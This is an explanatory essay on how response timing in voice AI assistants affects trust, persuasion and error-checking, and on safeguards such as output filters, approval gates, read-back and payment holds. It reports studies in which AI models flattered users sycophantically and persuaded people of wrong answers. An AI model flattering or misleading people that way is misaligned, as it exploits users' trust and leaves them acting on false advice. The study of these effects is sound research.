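A deadline limits the user's time to judge an answer, while a delay before the reply gives the user time before there is an answer to judge. Park (2020), in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, found that people can still use that time. Participants did simple visual recognition tasks with advice from an algorithm. When the algorithm took longer to respond, they followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, they often described using the wait to reflect on the task and compare their own estimation method with the algorithm's. They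 could do this because they had the picture in front of them, whereas a caller waiting to hear whether two medicines are safe to take together has nothing similar to study.

Delay also affects how good an answer seems, even when its quality is the same. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people use a text chatbot for tasks such as writing a slogan or advising a friend about a change of career. The chatbot always ran on GPT-4o, but its replies began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer did, and many took the longer waits as a sign that the AI was deliberating. The delay did not change how they worked, such as how often they sent new prompts.

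An instant reply might therefore make people slightly more sceptical. But the experiment tested no delay shorter than 2 seconds, and people can give a reply a low rating for thoughtfulness without having found a mistake in it.

By contrast, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) found in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* that people trusted an algorithm's predictions less when they came slowly. Maslych and colleagues also found that people thought spoken virtual characters were less competent when they responded more slowly, and were less willing to talk to them again.

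The difference may arise because people expect a forecast or a spoken reply at once but accept that career advice takes thought. In all of these studies, though, people used speed as a clue to quality. Maastricht University's *A system's response time and its psychological consequences* suggests that managers set an algorithm's response time so that staff trust its predictions more. This would be helpful if the predictions were good, but it would increase trust in bad predictions just as much.

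### What a listener can't do

A 40-second spoken answer is about 100 words long, and most adults can read that silently in less than half a minute. If the answer is about a medicine, they can also skip to the sentence about the dose and reread it. A listener has to ask for the dose again, and the system will generate a new reply, which may not match the old one. Written answers often link to their sources. A spoken answer can mention a leaflet, but the listener has to remember its name and find it.

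Some products restore part of the user's chance to review what was said. ChatGPT displays a transcript of a voice conversation, which the user can read afterwards. The transcript isn't much use to someone who is driving or washing dishes, and a caller to a restaurant's booking line doesn't get one.

Many blind people already rely on spoken answers that they can't check by looking. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026), which presents a map that people explore by touch and sound, reviews research on their trust in such answers. When blind and low-vision people believed an image recogniser, they were almost as certain of its wrong outputs as of its right ones. To check an answer, people tested the machine on something they already knew, used another sense, asked a sighted person or ran a second device, but the spoken answer was over before they had finished any of these checks.

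The blind participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) were content with short answers when little was at stake, but compared several apps when accuracy mattered. For medication, some preferred to ask a sighted person rather than risk a mistake. The researchers also mention earlier reports that new users accept answers without checking until they learn what kinds of mistakes the system makes. Sighted users of voice assistants, who can also read a medicine packet themselves, might learn the same caution, but only from mistakes they discover.

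Speech may also help some kinds of thinking. In *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, Jain and Wang (2026) analysed 957 debates between university students and an AI. Students who typed made shorter, more polished arguments. Those who spoke repeated themselves more but also explored a wider range of ideas. These are associations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If speech does have this effect, it would help someone working out what to ask a doctor more than someone checking a dose.

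### Does a spoken conversation persuade people more?

Conversation can be persuasive even in writing. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), adults in the UK discussed political issues with an AI in writing for nine minutes on average. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month later, 36 to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained. A study that compared a talking AI with a page of text therefore could not separate the effect of speech from the effect of conversation.

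People are also bad at recognising an unreliable adviser in a text conversation, even when they have several minutes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) chose 30 hard questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants answered them alone, then discussed five of them with an AI by text for up to five minutes each. One version of the AI always argued for the right answer and another always for the wrong one.

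The AI's persuasiveness depended on whether participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. When they did, the reliable AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. When they didn't, the reliable AI persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

These people accepted wrong answers even when they had five minutes to read and type, so the pace of speech can't be the only reason that users accept them from a voice assistant. Feedback helped a great deal, but the person with the two medicines may never get any. If they take both and feel fine, they may conclude that the answer was right.

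Two recent studies used speech. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) recruited 616 people in the UK and had most of them talk with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes. Participants could interrupt the AI, although the voice system was cascaded. Before and after, they rated their views on a scale from 0 (feminism has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

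Compared with the control group, people who talked to an AI with the "not far enough" position moved 0.96 points towards it. An AI with the opposite position moved people 0.38 points towards that position. When the AI had no assigned position, people still moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough". The researchers had told the AI to hold a position if it was tenable, but not to persuade anyone.

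These are real effects of a spoken conversation, but the experiment had no written version, and the researchers didn't vary how fast the AI replied. They say there is little evidence comparing voice agents with text agents.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) tested written and spoken conversations, and in both the AI changed people's opinions more than a control conversation did. However, only 24 people took part in the spoken version, and they could read a transcript during the conversation. The results show that an AI can persuade people in either form, but not which form is more persuasive.

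### Four weeks of ChatGPT by text or voice

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a trial published by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type or to talk, either to a version with a neutral, professional manner or to one with a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice.

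After adjusting for the time people spent with the chatbot, the researchers found that both voice groups were less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the text group, but the differences were tiny. On a five-point scale, dependence was 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice and 0.11 points lower with the engaging one. Among people who used the chatbot most each day, the advantages of voice faded. Heavy users of the neutral voice spent less time with other people than heavy users of text did, and had more problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use.

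The adjustment for time makes these results hard to interpret. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day and those with the neutral voice for 5.6, compared with 4.4 for text. People who used it longer also tended to be more dependent on it. If voice draws people into longer conversations and these increase their dependence, adjusting for time hides part of the effect of voice. Dependence may also cause the longer use. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether any version helped or harmed people overall.

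OpenAI's companion paper on the same trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), adds that people who were highly dependent at the start became less dependent with the engaging voice than with text. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, so some of the results may reflect its novelty.

Emotional dependence in this trial meant needing the chatbot and feeling distress without it. The trial didn't test whether people noticed mistakes, and someone who isn't emotionally dependent on a chatbot can still believe its wrong answer about medicines.

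Later work hasn't filled that gap. The trial ran on GPT-4o, before OpenAI had full-duplex voice. GPT-Live's system card scores the model for emotional reliance but doesn't follow users over time. Frantzi and colleagues measured opinions right after a single conversation. A four-week trial with GPT-Live or Gemini 4 Live would be more informative about the systems people use now, especially if it included questions the assistant got wrong.

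### Separating pace from warmth

A voice assistant that replies quickly usually sounds friendly too, and either quality could make people less critical. The evidence on friendliness is mixed. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people judged a flood-risk budget with help from an AI assistant. Neither a warm manner nor tailoring answers to the user made the assistant more persuasive, and the most persuasive version was neutral and untailored.

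Frantzi and colleagues rated nearly 90% or more of the conversations in each group as sycophantic, meaning the AI flattered people or avoided challenging them. Sycophancy wasn't linked to how much people's opinions changed, though people found the AI more persuasive when it was sycophantic. By contrast, Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. Neither study assigned flattery at random, so an AI may have flattered more when a conversation was already going well or badly.

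The four-week trial can't settle the matter, because the engaging voice differed from the neutral one in what it said as well as how it sounded. None of these studies varied warmth and speed separately. Here is how close the main experiments come to testing sub-second speech:

| Study | Format | Pace | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues | Written puzzles | With or without timers | Following bad advice |
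| Bago and colleagues | Written headlines | 7 seconds or no limit | Believing false claims |
| Tan and colleagues | Text chat | Replies after 2, 9 or 20 seconds | Ratings of the answers |
| Maslych and colleagues | Spoken chat | Replies after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds | Impressions of the speaker |
| Frantzi and colleagues | Spoken chat | Not varied | Changes of opinion |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or spoken chat | Not varied | Loneliness and dependence |

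The experiments that measured mistakes used writing, and those that used speech measured something else.

An experiment that separated these effects would give everyone the same scripted answers, including a few wrong ones. It would vary four things independently:

- whether the answer comes as text or speech
- whether it starts after a third of a second or after four seconds
- whether its manner is warm or neutral
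- whether the user has to respond at once or gets ten seconds first

Researchers should make some of the text disappear at the pace of speech. If people missed as many mistakes in the disappearing text as in the spoken answers, the problem would be that speech disappears, and a transcript might solve it. If they missed more in the spoken answers, the problem would be the voice itself. Researchers would also have to count how often people rejected correct answers, because someone who rejects every answer catches every mistake.

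Suppose people accept 40% of the wrong answers when the reply is slow and 50% when it is fast. If each person hears one wrong answer, a study would need about 390 people at each speed to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference. The same 780 people could also be used to compare a warm tone with a neutral one and hurried users with unhurried ones, because each person would be on one side of every comparison. Testing whether speech and haste make each other's effects worse would take several times as many people. A company the size of OpenAI could easily run a study that large.

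### Callers who keep people on the line

Phone fraudsters rush their victims deliberately, whereas most voice assistants rush their users by accident. A caller may claim to be from the victim's bank and say that thieves are emptying the account. Or the caller may use a cloned voice to pose as a grandchild who has been arrested and needs bail money. In both stories, the victim has to act before the call ends. The caller often insists that the victim stay on the line and tell nobody, which rules out calling the real bank or grandchild.

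A fast voice model could make these calls cheaper and smoother, because one operator can run many at once and the model can answer an objection before the victim has finished thinking it through. The experiments on deadlines suggest that urgency should make a false story easier to believe. Their participants judged headlines or alien medicines and had no reason to panic, so a frightened person may do much worse.

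The usual advice is to hang up and ring back on a number from the bank card or the family address book. This gives the victim time to think and an independent source to check with. They don't have to work out whether the voice was genuine, which matters because a good clone can fool a close relative.

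## Which pauses can be put back, and at what price?

Radio stations had to deal with unreviewed live speech long before AI companies did. When WKAP in Allentown, Pennsylvania, started a phone-in show in 1952, it taped the conversation and broadcast it about six seconds later. If a caller swore, the host had time to cut the word.

### The broadcaster's delay

Modern stations store the last few seconds of sound in digital memory. When someone says something unacceptable, an operator presses a "dump" button, which deletes the stored seconds and jumps to the live sound. This uses up the delay, so the station has no protection if the caller swears again. Early digital units from Eventide Audio rebuilt the delay by lengthening the tiny gaps between words. A unit from Telos Alliance can rebuild it by subtly slowing down the whole programme. If a unit slows the sound by 10%, it needs 70 seconds to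 rebuild a seven-second delay. According to Eventide Audio's *BD600 Broadcast Delay*, stations can set its current unit to hold between 4 and 80 seconds.

The delay gives a person the chance to cut speech before it airs, but everything airs unless that person acts. In February 2026, the BBC's broadcast of the British film awards began two hours after the event. It still included a racial slur that a guest, a Tourette's campaigner, had shouted during the ceremony (Michigan Public, 2026). The BBC's complaints unit found a breach of editorial standards, partly because the BBC had failed to edit out the slur, according to STV News' *BBC breached editorial standards over BAFTAs racial slur*.

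The delay works on a phone-in show because the host and the caller hear each other immediately. Only the audience hears them late, and it doesn't reply. Someone talking to a voice assistant would hear the speech late and also have to reply to it. A seven-second delay before each of ten replies would add 70 seconds to a short call. If the user said "Wait", they would be objecting to something the model had produced seven seconds earlier, and the model might already be on another subject. An AI newsreader whose audience doesn't reply could use the broadcaster's delay unchanged.

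### Holding speech for a few seconds

A shorter delay can leave time for an automated filter, though not for human review. OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* describes how a developer can build such a filter. The application holds back the model's audio, waits for a pause, and checks the transcript of the speech before it. If the transcript passes, the application plays the original audio. If it fails or the check takes too long, the application discards the audio and plays a safe alternative.

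If the assistant pauses about every 1.7 seconds, as often as people do on the phone, and the transcript and the check each take 0.3 seconds, the user hears the first words 2.3 seconds late. If the next stretch of speech lasts four seconds, the application can't approve it until 2.3 seconds after the first stretch has finished playing, so the voice falls silent in the middle of the answer. To avoid that gap, the application would have to start playing the answer 4.6 seconds late.

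Holding speech back for review restores a check on each stretch of speech but not on the whole answer, because a pause doesn't show that the model has finished and GPT-Live sends no signal at the end of a spoken response. Discarded speech also stays in the model's memory of the conversation, so the assistant may later refer to a warning that the user never heard, or build on advice that the filter removed. OpenAI recommends testing for this and suggests that most applications monitor speech as it plays instead of holding it back. It gives no figures for how much harm either method prevents.

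A company can review wording it knows in advance before anyone calls. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* recommends a verified recording when the exact words matter, because the model may paraphrase a script, add to it or stay silent. A person can approve the recording once, with no time pressure, and the application can play it immediately. This is the only remedy here that restores human approval of speech without making the caller wait. It works for a legal notice or first-aid instructions, but not for a question nobody anticipated.

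### Phrases that buy time

When an answer needs checking, the assistant can say something harmless in the meantime. "I'll check that before you take anything" takes about 2.7 seconds to say at a normal pace, which is long enough for many filters to check a short answer.

In Maslych and colleagues' virtual-reality experiment, some characters filled the wait with a thinking gesture and a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see". With delays of 4 or 6.5 seconds, the 54 participants rated these characters as quicker to respond than characters that waited in silence. The gesture and phrase did not clearly improve ratings of competence, engagement or the other qualities. A loading icon with a processing sound had no clear effect even on how quick the characters seemed.

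OpenAI's *Realtime 2.0 Prompting Guide* advises developers to avoid "Hmm" and "Let me think", the kind of phrase that worked in that experiment. It recommends a sentence about the action instead, such as "I'll check that order now", and warns that poor fillers can make the wait seem longer, but it cites no measurements. The experiment doesn't refute this advice, because its virtual characters also touched their chins or turned their heads, which a voice on the phone can't do.

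A filler is itself unchecked speech, so it shouldn't commit the assistant to anything. When Okafuji, Inoue and Ohira (2026) tested a conversational robot in a shopping mall, they limited its opening phrases to ten Japanese characters and did not let it use them to state facts, make suggestions or express strong agreement. Even so, they judged that 20 of the 251 phrases disrupted the conversation. When one visitor asked where Uniqlo was, the robot replied "Are you looking for something?" Most of the other failures were fragments that broke off. These failures were awkward but harmless, as the rules were meant to ensure.

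*Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) reports 12.82 seconds of silence for one of the systems it compared, and points out that a short filler hides only the beginning of such a gap. The paper's own model keeps talking about the problem while it reasons, so the paper also measures a new kind of delay, in which the answer is ready but the model is still thinking aloud. More talk also gives the model more chances to say something wrong. *Thinking While Speaking* (2025), which presents a fast model that talks while a slower one reasons, cites evidence that repeated corrections reduce users' trust and confidence.

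### Checking the request before replying

With OpenAI's turn-based voice models, a developer can turn off automatic replies but leave turn detection on, so that the application can check each request before it triggers a response. By default, the simpler turn detector waits for half a second of silence. If the transcript and the check take another 0.6 seconds, the model starts work 1.1 seconds after the user stops speaking. The review adds only 0.6 seconds of that delay, because the detector would have waited the half second anyway.

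A second detector estimates from the user's speech whether they have finished. According to OpenAI, it waits longer if someone trails off with an "um", up to eight seconds on its most patient setting, four by default and two on its most eager. This could help with requests whose harmful purpose comes last. The longest pause in LateIntent-Bench was 1.5 seconds, so a detector set to wait longer might have caught the harmful part. But the benchmark tested only full-duplex models, so it doesn't show how often this would work.

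An input check can't catch a wrong answer to a harmless question. "Can I take these two together?" would pass any sensible filter. The check also depends on a transcript that may contain mistakes.

Holding back a reply is harder with a full-duplex model. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* tells developers to remove the commands that trigger each spoken turn, because GPT-Live controls when it speaks. A developer can still hold back the result of a delegated question, but the model may keep speaking without it. A developer who needs silence until a check has passed has to control the playback, which brings back the drawbacks of an audio buffer.

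### Approval before an action

Delaying an action is easier because the conversation can continue. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a developer can mark a tool, such as one that makes refunds, as needing approval. When the model tries to use the tool, the application receives a request and can show the user a screen to approve or reject it. The tool doesn't run until the application sends back an approval. For tools on other companies' servers, OpenAI's voice interface requires approval by default, though developers can turn this off.

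This puts a human, the user, back in the loop, but it can fail in mundane ways. OpenAI's sample code approves the request immediately, beneath a comment telling the developer to ask the user first, so an application that copied it unchanged would approve every request without asking. The SDK also lets an application reuse one approval for later calls to the same tool during the session. If a bank allowed that for transfers, a customer could approve a £20 payment and not be asked before the next one, for £2,000, went through.

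A caller who says "yes" may be confirming a booking, showing that they are listening, or answering an earlier question. OpenAI suggests numbering each version of a request and discarding the old confirmation whenever the caller changes something. If a caller approves Thursday and then says "Actually, Friday", the approval for Thursday no longer counts.

Interrupting a voice assistant doesn't necessarily stop what it is doing. With GPT-Live, background work continues after the user interrupts the speech, unless the application cancels it. A caller who shouts "Stop!" during a payment and hears the voice go quiet may reasonably think the payment has stopped too. OpenAI makes the developer's application responsible for permissions and confirmations, and the application can enforce them even if the model misinterprets the conversation.

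### Reading back the details

Pilots repeat important instructions to the air traffic controller, who listens for mistakes. In *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (1993), Kim Cardosi studied recordings from US control centres and found that fewer than 1% of controllers' messages led to a wrong read-back. Mistakes were more common when a message contained more items. Sometimes the controller doesn't notice the mistake, which aviation specialists call a hearback error.

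Hospitals use the same method for test results. In *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information* (2004), Barenfanger and colleagues had laboratory staff ask the person on the phone to repeat the message. They found errors in 29 of 822 calls, or 3.5%. The read-back took about 13 seconds per call, or roughly six minutes for each error found. That is worth the time if the error would have put one patient's result in another's file, but not if it would have been a minor mistake.

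OpenAI recommends that voice agents read account numbers and similar codes back digit by digit, since saying them as one large number can hide an error. It also recommends that the agent state the amount, the target and the consequence before a payment. OpenAI's example, which asks whether to charge $248.16 to the card on file, takes about eight seconds to say and answer.

Read-back, like other forms of repair, is better at catching the system's misunderstandings of the user than its false claims. If a pharmacist's assistant gave a caller the wrong dose and had them repeat it, the repetition would only help the caller remember the wrong dose.

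### When people say yes out of habit

People who approve nearly everything may stop reading what they approve. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed different consent dialogs to more than 80,000 users of a privacy tool. People were more likely to accept when the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, probably because years of licence agreements had taught them to click "accept".

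Users of AI agents also give up approval steps as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have switched from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That makes sense for code, which a programmer can change back, but not for a bank transfer, which is hard to reverse.

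None of this evidence covers spoken confirmations, which could become automatic faster or more slowly than clicks do. Either way, if an agent gets one request in 500 wrong, a customer who confirms each one will say "yes" 499 times for every time they should say "no". OpenAI warns developers against the instruction "Always ask for confirmation before doing anything", because it leads to pointless questions about harmless lookups. If an agent asks only before serious actions, people confirm less often and may be less likely to say "yes" out of habit.

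The form of the question could matter too. "Shall I send it?" is easy to answer yes to without thinking. "How much are you sending, and to whom?" takes a few seconds longer, but the customer has to supply the details, and the agent can compare them with the payment it has prepared. This is a plausible improvement that needs a trial with real callers.

### Cooling-off periods

The law gives people time to think after some purchases they may have made under pressure. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule lets people cancel many purchases made at their home until midnight of the third business day after the sale. The European Union generally allows 14 days for doorstep sales and for contracts made over the phone. The 14-day period would normally apply when a voice agent sells something to a European consumer by phone.

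Few buyers seem to use their right to cancel. For *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), Jeff Sovern surveyed sellers, most of whom reported that few or no buyers cancelled. Most buyers may have been happy with their purchases, or they may never have read the notice. Sellers may also put less pressure on buyers who can cancel, in which case the rule would help people who never use it. The survey relied on the sellers' own accounts, so it can't show which explanation is right.

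A cooling-off period lets the sale stand unless the buyer acts, so it doesn't help people who forget, feel embarrassed or don't realise they made a mistake. Requiring the buyer to confirm the sale before it takes effect gives stronger protection. EU law allows member states to require written confirmation of an offer made by phone, so that the consumer is bound only after signing it or agreeing in writing. The drawback is that people who do want the product have to take an extra step to get it.

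Neither rule helps with advice that takes effect at once, such as advice to swallow a tablet. A customer has 14 days to cancel a savings plan, but money sent to a fraudster may be gone long before then, so a hold has to come before the payment. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to delay a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

### Changing to text, slowing down or ending the call

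A voice assistant can move the risky part of an answer to text. It might say "I've put the doses on your screen" and show them only after a filter has checked the complete message. This restores both the check of the whole answer and the user's chance to reread it. Generating and checking a short message might take two or three seconds, and the user then needs time to read it. GPT-Live already shows support resources as text in some risky conversations. The method fails when the user is driving, has only a landline or never opens the message.

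A written summary after the call adds no waiting during it. It can reveal a misunderstanding, such as a booking for the wrong day, while it can still be corrected. But a summary based only on the conversation may repeat the misunderstanding. In long sessions, GPT-Live also condenses older parts of the conversation and can drop details. OpenAI therefore tells developers to keep confirmed actions in their own records, and a summary should come from those records.

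Slower speech gives listeners more time to follow an answer. ChatGPT's voice slows down if the user asks, and developers using the turn-based models can set the playback speed from 0.25 to 1.5 times normal. At 80% of normal speed, a 40-second answer takes 50 seconds. Slower playback could also help a filter that checks speech the model has generated in advance. In the earlier example, the verdict on a harmful phrase at the 20th character came after 1.8 seconds, half a second too late. At 70% of normal speed, the phrase would end after 1.9 seconds, so the filter would stop it just in time. Slowing down would help much less with a full-duplex model that generates speech as it plays, because the transcript would slow down too.

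The experiments on deadlines can't show whether people notice more mistakes in slower speech. Someone who has to ask for a slower pace must first realise that they are missing something.

Ending the call gives the user as much time as they want, but rules out a spoken correction. Offering to ring back with a checked answer is gentler, but it teaches customers to trust incoming calls from their bank, and fraudsters exploit that trust. The bank could instead give the customer a reference for the checked answer and ask them to ring the number on their card.

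### How a bank could divide up the delays

A bank could use several of these remedies without slowing every reply. Suppose its voice agent has already established who is calling, and handles three kinds of request. The times below are assumptions, chosen to show how the design works:

| Request | What happens first | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| "What's my balance?" | The bank's system supplies the figure and the agent says it | None |
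| "Should I move my savings into the two-year account?" | A filter checks each sentence before the customer hears it | 1.1 seconds |
| "Send £2,000 to my builder" | The agent reads back the details, then the customer confirms them in writing | 32 seconds |

The agent should use the bank's figure for the balance instead of composing its own answer. GPT-Live may paraphrase information it receives, so the bank could have its own software speak the number.

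For the savings question, a stronger model writes the answer as text. Assume it starts writing two seconds after the question and produces one 75-character sentence a second. The filter takes 0.3 seconds per sentence. Without the filter, the voice could begin after 2.2 seconds, once the model had written the first few words. Waiting for the first full sentence and filtering it delays the voice to 3.3 seconds, and the agent can say "I'll look at both accounts" in the meantime. Each sentence takes five seconds to say, so the filter easily stays ahead of the voice.

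An eight-sentence answer takes 40 seconds to speak, but the filter has read all of it after 10.3 seconds, when the customer has heard only the first seven seconds. If the answer leaves out that the money will be locked away for two years, a final check can add the warning while the customer is still listening. The bank would do even better to require that warning in the first sentence, in case the customer hangs up early.

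The voice has to say the approved sentences exactly, or the check loses much of its value. A cascaded voice system does this because its last stage reads text aloud. With GPT-Live, the bank would have to turn the approved text into audio itself, mute the model during playback, and stop the audio if the customer interrupts. The older cascaded design may therefore be better for advice.

The transfer has the longest delay. The agent spends 12 seconds reading back the amount and the account number. The bank's app then displays both, and the customer takes 20 seconds to read them and type the amount. A spoken "yes" doesn't release the money. If the customer changes the amount, they must confirm the transfer again, and if they do nothing for ten minutes, the bank cancels the request. Meanwhile, the agent can answer other questions, but it must say that the transfer is still pending.

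Suppose that out of 100 calls, 70 are about balances, 20 are about advice and 10 are about transfers. The checks then add 342 seconds, or about 3.4 seconds per call. If the bank instead delayed every reply by five seconds, a call with six replies would take 30 seconds longer, and a customer could still send money to the wrong account by carelessly saying "yes".

The design depends on sorting requests correctly. "Have I got enough for the rent?" sounds like a balance question. If the account holds £900 and the rent is £800, the agent may say yes, although a £300 loan payment is due tomorrow. The bank should treat such questions as advice and apply the stricter check to any request that could belong to two categories. A customer under pressure from a fraudster may type whatever the fraudster tells them to, so for a large payment to a new account, the bank would need a longer hold and a person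 to call the customer.

### When waiting does the harm

Delay can hurt people as well as protect them. The chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by 7 to 10% for every minute without resuscitation and defibrillation, according to a widely used estimate, so half a minute of filters and read-backs could reduce a patient's chances by around 4%. An assistant should tell anyone reporting a cardiac arrest to call emergency services at once, and play chest-compression instructions that clinicians have approved in advance.

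Banks also face emergencies, such as when a customer reports a stolen card. The bank should freeze the card before checking the report, and require the written confirmation only to unfreeze it. Freezing the wrong card is a nuisance, but the bank can reverse it in minutes, whereas it may never recover money that a thief spends while the bank checks.

Some customers use a voice service because they can't easily use a written one. Typing an amount into an app may be impossible for someone with a severe tremor, and hard for someone who is blind or reads poorly. If the bank offers no alternative, these customers lose a service that others keep. The agent could read the details back and let the customer confirm by entering a code on the phone's keypad, or after a fixed wait. Someone who finds both difficult should be able to reach a staff member.

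People who stammer or take time to find words need the system to wait longer before it treats their turn as finished. They may want it to wait eight seconds when they pause, but then to answer without delay. A single setting that slowed the whole conversation would give them that longer wait, but it would also delay the answers unnecessarily.

Written confirmations can also put people at risk. Someone moving money to leave an abusive partner may share a phone or an email account with that partner. For them, a message that names the amount and the new account could be more dangerous than a mistaken transfer. The bank would have to let customers choose in advance where these messages go, and offer a way to confirm transfers without leaving anything on the screen.
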